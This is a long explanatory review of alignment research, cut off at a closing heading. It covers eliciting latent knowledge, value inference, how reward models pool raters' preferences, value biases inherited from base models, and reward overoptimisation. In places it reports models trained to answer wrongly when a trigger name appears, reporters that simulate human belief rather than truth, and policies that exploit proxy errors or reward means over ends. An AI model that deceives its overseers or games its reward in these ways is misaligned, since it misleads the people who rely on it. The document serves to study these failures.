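Christiano and Xu's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited proposals in early 2022, received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved two years later. Some experimental evidence is encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' middle layers could still usually recover the right answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this type of result,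 along with evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, to argue that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But the researchers could check their probes against known right answers, which nobody has in the vault example.

### Values that refer to a person's own model of the world

Both reporters have to put their answers in terms that people use. In the essay *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what those terms refer to. People care about trees, friends and whether a stranger is happy, and they infer all of these from what they see and hear. These are latent variables, meaning quantities in a person's model of the world that the person doesn't observe directly. Yet people care about the things themselves and not just the evidence for them, so they want others to be happy and not just to smile.

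In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person rarely notices, and ranks a world low only when mass graves appear in the news. The system could conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. This resembles the example of the hidden error messages, and the remedy seems to be to optimise for what is true rather than what the person believes.

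That remedy assumes that the person's concepts match something in the world. Someone might sincerely want ghosts to be happy. A system whose model of the world has no ghosts in it cannot make them happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy isn't what the person asked for. A milder form of the problem arises when a daughter wants her dead father to be at peace, and the assistant still has to plan the funeral. The system's predictions may be wrong if it uses her model of the world, but her wish may not refer to anything if it uses its own.

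Even perfectly rational people can have values that their behaviour doesn't show, because their choices depend only on what they expect those choices to affect. For example, someone's behaviour may not show that she cares about the happiness of people she will never meet or influence.

Wentworth thinks some concepts are unlike "ghost". "Tree", for example, picks out a pattern that any good model of the world would probably contain, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. A commenter on the essay adds that people have often discovered that something they valued doesn't exist, and proposes that AI systems learn how people would, on reflection, want to revise their concepts. That seems right for the daughter, who could say what she would like done if her father's peace turned out to be a matter of her family's comfort. But the system would also have to infer these revisions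 from what people say and do, with all the difficulties above.

### Assumptions that could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that to learn what people value, an observer has to start with "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rationally they pursue it. Behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions.

Psychology can supply assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, whereas behavioural research suggests that they discount short delays especially steeply. Skalse and Abate describe methods that allow for this and for people's attitudes to risk. Drawing on psychology is the best-tested response to the problem, since Chan and colleagues found that better choice rules reduced the error in inferred values. It also rules out the explanation that a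 woman eats cake because she hates it, as no psychologist thinks that people systematically pursue what they hate. It helps less with ordinary conflicts. If she vows every morning to give up cake and eats it every evening, steep discounting may predict both the vow and the eating, but it doesn't show which reflects what she values.

Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the choice rule from data instead of writing it down, but according to Skalse and Abate, they met significant practical difficulties. Another option is to look inside the decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either because she has estimated from the cards that she will win, or because she has judged from Bob's confidence that he will win and wants to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but if Alice were a short program, someone could tell which reason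 she had by reading the code. If Alice were human, they would first have to work out which brain activity corresponds to "Bob's confidence".

Language models might supply the needed assumptions more easily, since GPT-4o's inferences in the sweets experiment closely matched people's. Such a model would surely infer that the woman likes cake. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose using this kind of knowledge to interpret feedback. They describe an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A system that modelled the raters' mistake could infer that they meant to approve of grasping. Lang and Forré suggest building models of raters' beliefs from the internal representations of large pretrained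 models, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the idea.

Knowledge from pretraining greatly reduces the problem identified by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it rules out explanations of behaviour that no human would consider. It helps much less with errors that people share, such as overrating one another's rationality. Pretraining is good at teaching a model what a human observer would conclude, but, as with the human simulator in the vault example, the model can predict that conclusion correctly even when the conclusion is wrong.

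The most natural objection is that people infer one another's values every day, from less data than an AI system has. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. This explains why two friends of the cake-eater would agree about her. But their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because people who share a false assumption will agree anyway. People also don't share all of their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, then sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant can probably learn to read a client about as well as a perceptive stranger from the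 same culture would. It can learn much less from people's skill at reading one another when it has to understand the client's estranged brother, or judge a plan whose consequences none of them can follow.

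## How many people's comparisons become one reward model

A reward model learns from many raters, who disagree with one another. The standard training method treats their disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats the same method as a voting system, which favours some preferences over others whether or not anyone intended it to. Besides the raters' preferences, a reward model's scores reflect some of the leanings of the language model it is built on.

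### Fitting one score for everyone

The Bradley–Terry model applies the choice rule from the cake example to pairs of answers. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that a rater comparing answers x and y prefers x with probability

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, which means minimising

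loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

Suppose 100 raters compare a short reply to the grieving daughter with a long one, and 75 prefer the short one. If both replies have the same score, the loss is 69.3. If the short reply scores 3 points higher, the loss rises to 79.9, because each of the 25 dissenting judgments now adds about 3. The loss is lowest, at 56.2, when the short reply scores about 1.1 points higher. With that gap, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the short reply 75 per cent of the time.

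That lead would be correct if all 100 raters were alike and each chose the short reply three times out of four. Training would produce the same lead if 75 raters always wanted the short reply and 25 always wanted the long one. The formula has no term for who is judging, so the reward model comes out the same whether the raters share a mild preference or split into two groups with firm, opposite preferences.

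In practice, a neural network computes the scores, and adjusting its weights to improve one score changes many others. This lets a reward model score a funeral plan that no rater ever saw, but its scores can also contradict the raters' judgments. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues about reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank an answer above one that every rater preferred to it. The same few weights must fit all the comparisons, so many comparisons about something else can outweigh a unanimous judgment. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible models.

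### When weak preferences outvote strong ones

Bradley–Terry scores reflect how often people prefer an answer, not how much they prefer it. Suppose 100 users value two answers as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | 60 users | 40 users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

Sixty users slightly prefer A to B, while the other forty find A useless and B ideal, so B is clearly better on average. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with that user's values from the table, multiplied by β, in place of the scores. As in the cake example, β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. If β is 20, each of the sixty picks A 88 per cent of the time and the forty almost never do. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53 per cent, of all comparisons. The reward model gives A the higher score, and a system that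 maximises the score will always answer A, which delivers about half the satisfaction that B would.

If β is 10, each of the sixty picks A only 73 per cent of the time, so A's share of the choices falls to 44 per cent and the reward model correctly scores B higher. Above a β of about 16, A's share passes 50 per cent and the model scores A higher.

So the reward model gets a worse answer from more reliable raters, because people's inconsistency carries information about how much they care. Someone who hardly cares which answer they get will often pick the one they like slightly less, so the votes of a large group of nearly indifferent users partly cancel out. As β rises, raters choose more consistently, and a slight preference comes to count as much as a strong one.

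The failure at a β of 20 requires very consistent users, who would choose something worth 0 over something worth 1 only about twice in a billion tries. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) illustrates its results with a β of about 4.6, at which users would make that mistake 1 per cent of the time and A would win only 37 per cent of comparisons. This inconsistency helps, but developers can remove it. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority vote, which would turn A's 53 per cent into an outright win.

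A better formula for the reward model would not solve the problem, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information. A would also win 53 per cent of comparisons if all 100 users valued it at 0.506 and B at 0.5, and in that population A would be the slightly better answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever the probability of choosing an answer is not a straight-line function of how much more the user values it. With a straight line, the average share of wins would reveal the average difference in value. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens at the ends, so the average underweights strong preferences.

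### The link to Borda voting

With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking matches a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen rival. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards rank answers in exactly this order, provided that there are unlimited comparisons and that training can set each answer's reward freely. At the minimum of the loss, every answer y satisfies

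average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda score of y.

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the rewards predict for y. It always rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

Suppose raters compare three replies to the daughter: a checklist (A), a detailed plan (B) and a suggestion to ring a funeral director (C). Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C; 30 rank them B, C, A; and 10 rank them C, A, B. Each rater always chooses the reply they rank higher.

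| | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Borda score after adding a paraphrase of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist (A) | 70% against B, 60% against C | 65% | 63% |
| Detailed plan (B) | 30% against A, 90% against C | 60% | 70% |
| Funeral director (C) | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% | 33% |

At first the checklist ranks highest. Then someone adds a slightly reworded version of C, and raters split evenly between the two versions. The detailed plan now ranks highest, even though nobody's opinion of the three ideas has changed and 60 of the 100 raters rank the checklist first. This happens because raters prefer the detailed plan to C by a wide margin, and the comparison with C now counts twice.

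Language models produce paraphrases like this all the time, so the problem arises in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

The Borda rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That can be an advantage in a product for millions of people, but critics usually object that it rewards bland answers.

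Scores also have to become behaviour, and this step can squeeze out minority views further. Standard RLHF penalises a system for moving away from its starting point. The measure is KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another. Under this penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × exp(k × its reward),

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. If 60 per cent of raters prefer "yes" and 40 per cent prefer "no", the reward for "yes" is higher by 0.41. A system that starts out evenly split will answer "yes" 60 per cent of the time if k is 1, but 98 per cent of the time if k is 10. A system that already answered "yes" 60 per cent of the time will reach 69 per cent even if k is 1, because the starting probability counts as well. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024)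 attributes a bias of this kind to the KL penalty, and warns of "preference collapse", an extreme case in which training virtually disregards minority preferences.

### How much satisfaction pooling can cost

Gölz and colleagues use the distortion ratio to measure how much satisfaction is lost by pooling. This is the average satisfaction the best possible system would deliver, divided by the average satisfaction the trained system delivers. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the example with 60 and 40 users, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36, or about 1.9. They then ask how large the ratio can get for the least favourable population. They assume that users value answers between 0 and 1, that every user has a personal Bradley–Terry rule with the same β, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

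Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are many possible answers, one of which divides users. 19 per cent of them value it at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81 per cent value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group's strong preference almost exactly cancels the large group's weak one, and with slightly adjusted numbers every comparison comes out 50–50. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can then identify the divisive answer, however much data it has, even though that answer is worth about 2.3 times as much on average as any other. The method can only guess, and with many answers it will nearly always guess wrong.

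Pushing this example to its limit gives a floor that no method can beat in the worst case:

distortion ratio = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

At a β of 4.6 this is 2.34, and for large β it is close to β/2.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this floor. It estimates how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, rather than giving each answer a single score, and treats these win rates as the payoffs of a game between two systems. Each system chooses how often to give each answer, and training looks for a mixture that no rival mixture beats on average. In the funeral example, it would always give the checklist, which beats both alternatives. Adding an exact copy of C would make no difference, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still matter. Suppose instead that three equal groups rank three replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each reply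 then beats one rival and loses to the other, both by two to one, so Nash learning gives each reply a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee for Nash learning holds for any population, any way of picking the pairs to compare, and any KL limit on how far the system can move from its starting point. Their results for RLHF are much worse. The table shows how the worst-case ratio grows when β is large.

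| | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best that any method can guarantee | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | at least exponential in β |

The results for RLHF also apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The exponential result comes from an example with three replies and a β of 10. Nearly all users value an excellent reply at 1, an adequate one at 0.1 and an eccentric one at 0. Three users in 10,000 love the eccentric reply and value the others at 0. The excellent reply appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as either of the others, so raters compare the adequate and eccentric replies almost entirely with it, and both nearly always lose. But the eccentric reply wins 0.035 per cent of the time, mostly because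 of the few users who love it, and the adequate one wins 0.027 per cent, so the eccentric reply gets the higher reward.

This would do no harm if the system could give the excellent reply. But suppose its starting model almost never produces that reply, and the KL limit stops training from making it common. The system then chooses the eccentric reply over the adequate one, although the adequate one is worth more than 300 times as much on average.

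Nash learning avoids this problem, but it doesn't recover the lost information about strength. In the example with 60 and 40 users and a β of 20, A wins most comparisons, so Nash learning would also choose A every time. This is consistent with its guarantee, because the floor at that β is 10 and the actual ratio is only 1.9.

The same mathematics applies to rankings of AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asks visitors to compare answers from two anonymous models and fits one Bradley–Terry score per model. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one. They are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because their worst results for RLHF arise when pairs are chosen unevenly.

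### The reply from Oko and colleagues

The example with the eccentric reply depends on the raters nearly always seeing a reply that the system practically never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the system's own starting distribution. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the second partly revises her own earlier conclusion.

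They found that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. In what they call a representative regime, the worst-case distortion ratio grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting system gives it. Without the mismatch, the distortion ratio grows in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

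The bound grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the mismatch. If an answer is 10 times as common in the comparisons as in the system's own output, its log ratio is 2.3. If it is 10,000 times as common, the log ratio is 9.2, so a mismatch 1,000 times larger only quadruples the bound. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

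The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions:

- Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the comparisons and the system's output, while Oko and colleagues limit it with B.
- Gölz and colleagues analyse standard RLHF. Oko and colleagues analyse a version with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before the system trains on them.
- The guarantee for Nash learning is an exact figure. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the new result for RLHF matches only its rate of growth, so RLHF could still be worse by some constant factor.

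Which assumptions are realistic depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer is close to the matched case if it asks raters to compare fresh answers from the system it is about to train, but may be far from it if it reuses a public collection of other systems' answers. The newer result makes it much harder to argue that RLHF generally fails whenever users disagree, but it only partly supports current practice because it depends on clipping and good sampling.

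All these figures describe worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller. Brodkey and colleagues offer a rare measurement based on real preferences. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and turned them into one simulated comparison per person. They trained several methods on these comparisons, then used the ratings of people held out from training to see how satisfied different groups would be. The groups overlapped and included people with children and people who work from home.

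Nash learning had an average distortion ratio of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst, which means that group got about 78 per cent of the satisfaction its own best mixture of coffees would have provided. This loss is mild compared with what the theory allowed. The simulated raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case.

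But the population-wide methods did worse by this measure than handing out the four coffees at random, which had a ratio of 1.12. They raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. A method that could use people's group membership to serve them differently had a ratio of 1.08. The researchers chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the same ratings, and they did not test RLHF itself. Still, the experiment shows that a method can do well on average, which is all that the guarantees of Gölz and Oko cover, while leaving some people worse off than no training would have.

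### What reward models inherit from their base models

A reward model is an adapted language model, so its scores may partly reflect the original model's value biases, whereas the theory of pooling assumes that they come from the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much those biases persist after the adaptation.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers asked reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had built two of these models with the same comparison data, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

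The new study examined ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The main test scored words from dictionaries that psychologists built to measure values. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

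Among answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were of medium size (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models put relationships ahead of achievement among their top answers, but the Llama-based ones did so by a smaller margin. In the ten highest-scoring tokens from the vocabulary shared by all the models, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based ones averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

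A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went the same way when the question was about the worst thing, so they may reflect a general tendency to favour certain words more than a difference in values.

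To find the source of this difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models that the reward models were built on. Small versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning, so the difference dates from pretraining.

The researchers also found a way to compare any two language models as if one were the result of training the other on a reward. RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by an exponential function of the reward, so working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as an implied reward. The raw ratio is often dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

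score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma answers "Love" 60 per cent of the time and Llama 20 per cent, the score for "Love" is 0.4 × log(0.2 / 0.6), or −0.44. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with words about authority, and the score picked those words out. They then compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

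The best evidence that reward models inherit these leanings comes from controlled training runs. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with the same settings and comparisons. One set of runs used Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. Another used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. Only the base model differed within each pair, so any difference in the scores had to come from it.

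In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed as training went on, but the rankings settled about a third of the way through with a gap still between them. The Gemma version raised its scores for words such as "choice", and the Llama version raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". Across all the runs, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference, and it hardly mattered which collection they came from.

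Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's. Its gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and, if anything, seemed to widen. The model still differed from the other two after training on about 100,000 comparisons.

The other exception is a pair of reward models that Yang and colleagues built on Llama and Gemma. These still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues say that separating the effect of the method from that of the base model would take more targeted experiments.

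Nobody has yet shown how the leanings survive inside the network. One plausible reason is that comparisons constrain only the differences in reward between answers that raters saw, or between answers that the network treats as similar to those. If few raters had to choose between freedom and love, the training data would contain little information about that choice, and the reward model would rely on what the base model had learned from text.

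The practical importance of these leanings is also uncertain. Almost all the tests used one-word answers to very general questions, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. Christian and colleagues did not train assistants on the reward models, so they haven't shown that a Llama-based reward model would produce an assistant that, say, gives the daughter more advice about her independence and less about her brother. What they have shown is that two developers can use the same raters, the same comparisons and the same formula, and still end up optimising for different values. (How optimisation magnifies errors in a reward model is a separate question, as is how far more varied feedback would help.)

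## Why optimising a learned proxy makes its errors larger

A reward model's mistakes do little harm while it only scores answers. They start to matter when training searches for high-scoring answers, because an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

### How a search selects for error

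Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 funeral plans and a reward model scores each one as V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the reward model's error. Suppose also that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is then right on average.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the top plan scores about 5.4. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average only half of that, about 2.7, is true value. The plan with the highest true value is worth about 3.9. The other 2.7 of the top plan's score is error, even though the reward model's error on a randomly picked plan averages zero.

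Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If V and X are independent and normal with a mean of 0, then

expected true value = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Under this rule, more searching never hurts. The best-scoring of a million plans would have a true value of about 3.4, although the reward model would overrate it by the same amount.

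The result changes if very large errors are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a plan by more than x points is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest of 10,000 such errors is typically around 120. The plans' true values differ by only a few points, so the plan with the largest error almost always gets the highest score. Its true value is close to 0 on average, no better than that of a plan picked at random.

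A KL penalty, which discourages a system from moving far from its starting point, may not prevent this. With the same errors, the starting system overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points, and those answers are overrated by 2,000 points on average. A system that produced such answers 1 per cent of the time would gain about 20 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could gain as much by producing one answer in 100,000 that is overrated by more than a million points, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. In either case, its other answers would be no better than before.

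Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some system achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a system. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially, a limit on KL divergence also limits the reward. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

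Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would greatly overrate, but the best sequence they found was extremely improbable. Using it in 1 per cent of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13 but add less than 0.03 to the average reward. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though a more powerful search might find worse cases.

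### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They then scored the results with the gold model.

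The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score went on rising, which they called overoptimisation. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting system, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that system. The coefficient α measures how much optimisation helps early on, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and the method of optimisation.

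With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of a million would reduce the gain to 1.02. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at about 2.7, and the gain falls to zero at about d = 7.4.

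Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The related formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it described the results of these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve.

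Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the rule above, true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that errors depend on an answer's quality. In an example adapted from theirs, a reward model scores very good and very bad plans perfectly, but its errors on mediocre plans (those with a true value between −1 and 1) have a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors are light-tailed and average 0 at every level of quality, the highest of 10,000 scores will almost always go to a mediocre plan.

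### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. The table follows the system from a made-up starting point.

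| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement start out low. After the midpoint, each gain in them is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. More data about revenue and engagement would not help, because the proxy already measures both correctly.

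Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system reaches a stable state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature could still fall, lowering it would free resources for a feature the proxy includes. This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. But the loss can grow without limit, whichever features the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are one common reason the first condition holds.

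They also analyse two remedies. One is for the system to hold constant every feature the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody has a list of those features. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision.

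Giving something too much weight can cause similar trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a proxy that rewards a means to an end even slightly can cause severe misalignment. Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 points and the next job takes 40 steps to arrive, so finishing jobs earns about 2.5 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each step of preparation, the highest-scoring strategy is to prepare forever and never finish a job.

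### Larger reward models and more comparisons

In the 2022 experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models withstood more optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar benefit when training language models to write stories. The judges used as reward models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a fixed 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes rated the stories. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, training with larger ones produced better writers, even when the judge was larger than the writer.

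A judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict how well it would train a writer. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter judge about existing stories, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One of those writers reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

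More comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimisation as a choice among answers with independent, normally distributed true values, and prove that

gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1 and p is 1 per cent, the gain is at most 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. Raising K above 5.3 in the first case, or 9.9 in the second, cannot increase the maximum gain and risks overoptimisation. Developers should therefore raise K only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

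To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score grew roughly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about as well as one based on the square root of log M, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

### Ensembles

Developers can't always afford a much larger reward model, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examined combining several smaller ones. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average score has variance

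v = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models cuts the variance to 62.5 per cent of its original value, and averaging infinitely many would cut it only to 50 per cent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that when a search picks the best of n answers, these errors cause an average overstatement of at most √(2v log n), provided that their distribution has tails roughly as light as a normal distribution's. An ensemble therefore lowers the overstatement, but searching through more answers raises it again.

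The measured benefit is modest. Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than using a single model. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. The system that wrote the answers was weak, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32, so the benefit could differ in other settings.

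An ensemble of reward models can't remove an error that all its members share, and their agreement doesn't show whether they are all right or all wrong. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained system approaches the one that the members' average bias would produce. A preference for long answers is probably one such shared error. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the members of an ensemble differed only in their random seeds. Answers still grew to nearly the maximum length when training penalised disagreement among the members, but stayed shorter when it used the lowest score that any member gave. Reward models inherit leanings from their base models, so an ensemble built on several base models should do better than one built on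 just one.

### KL penalties, early stopping and fresh comparisons

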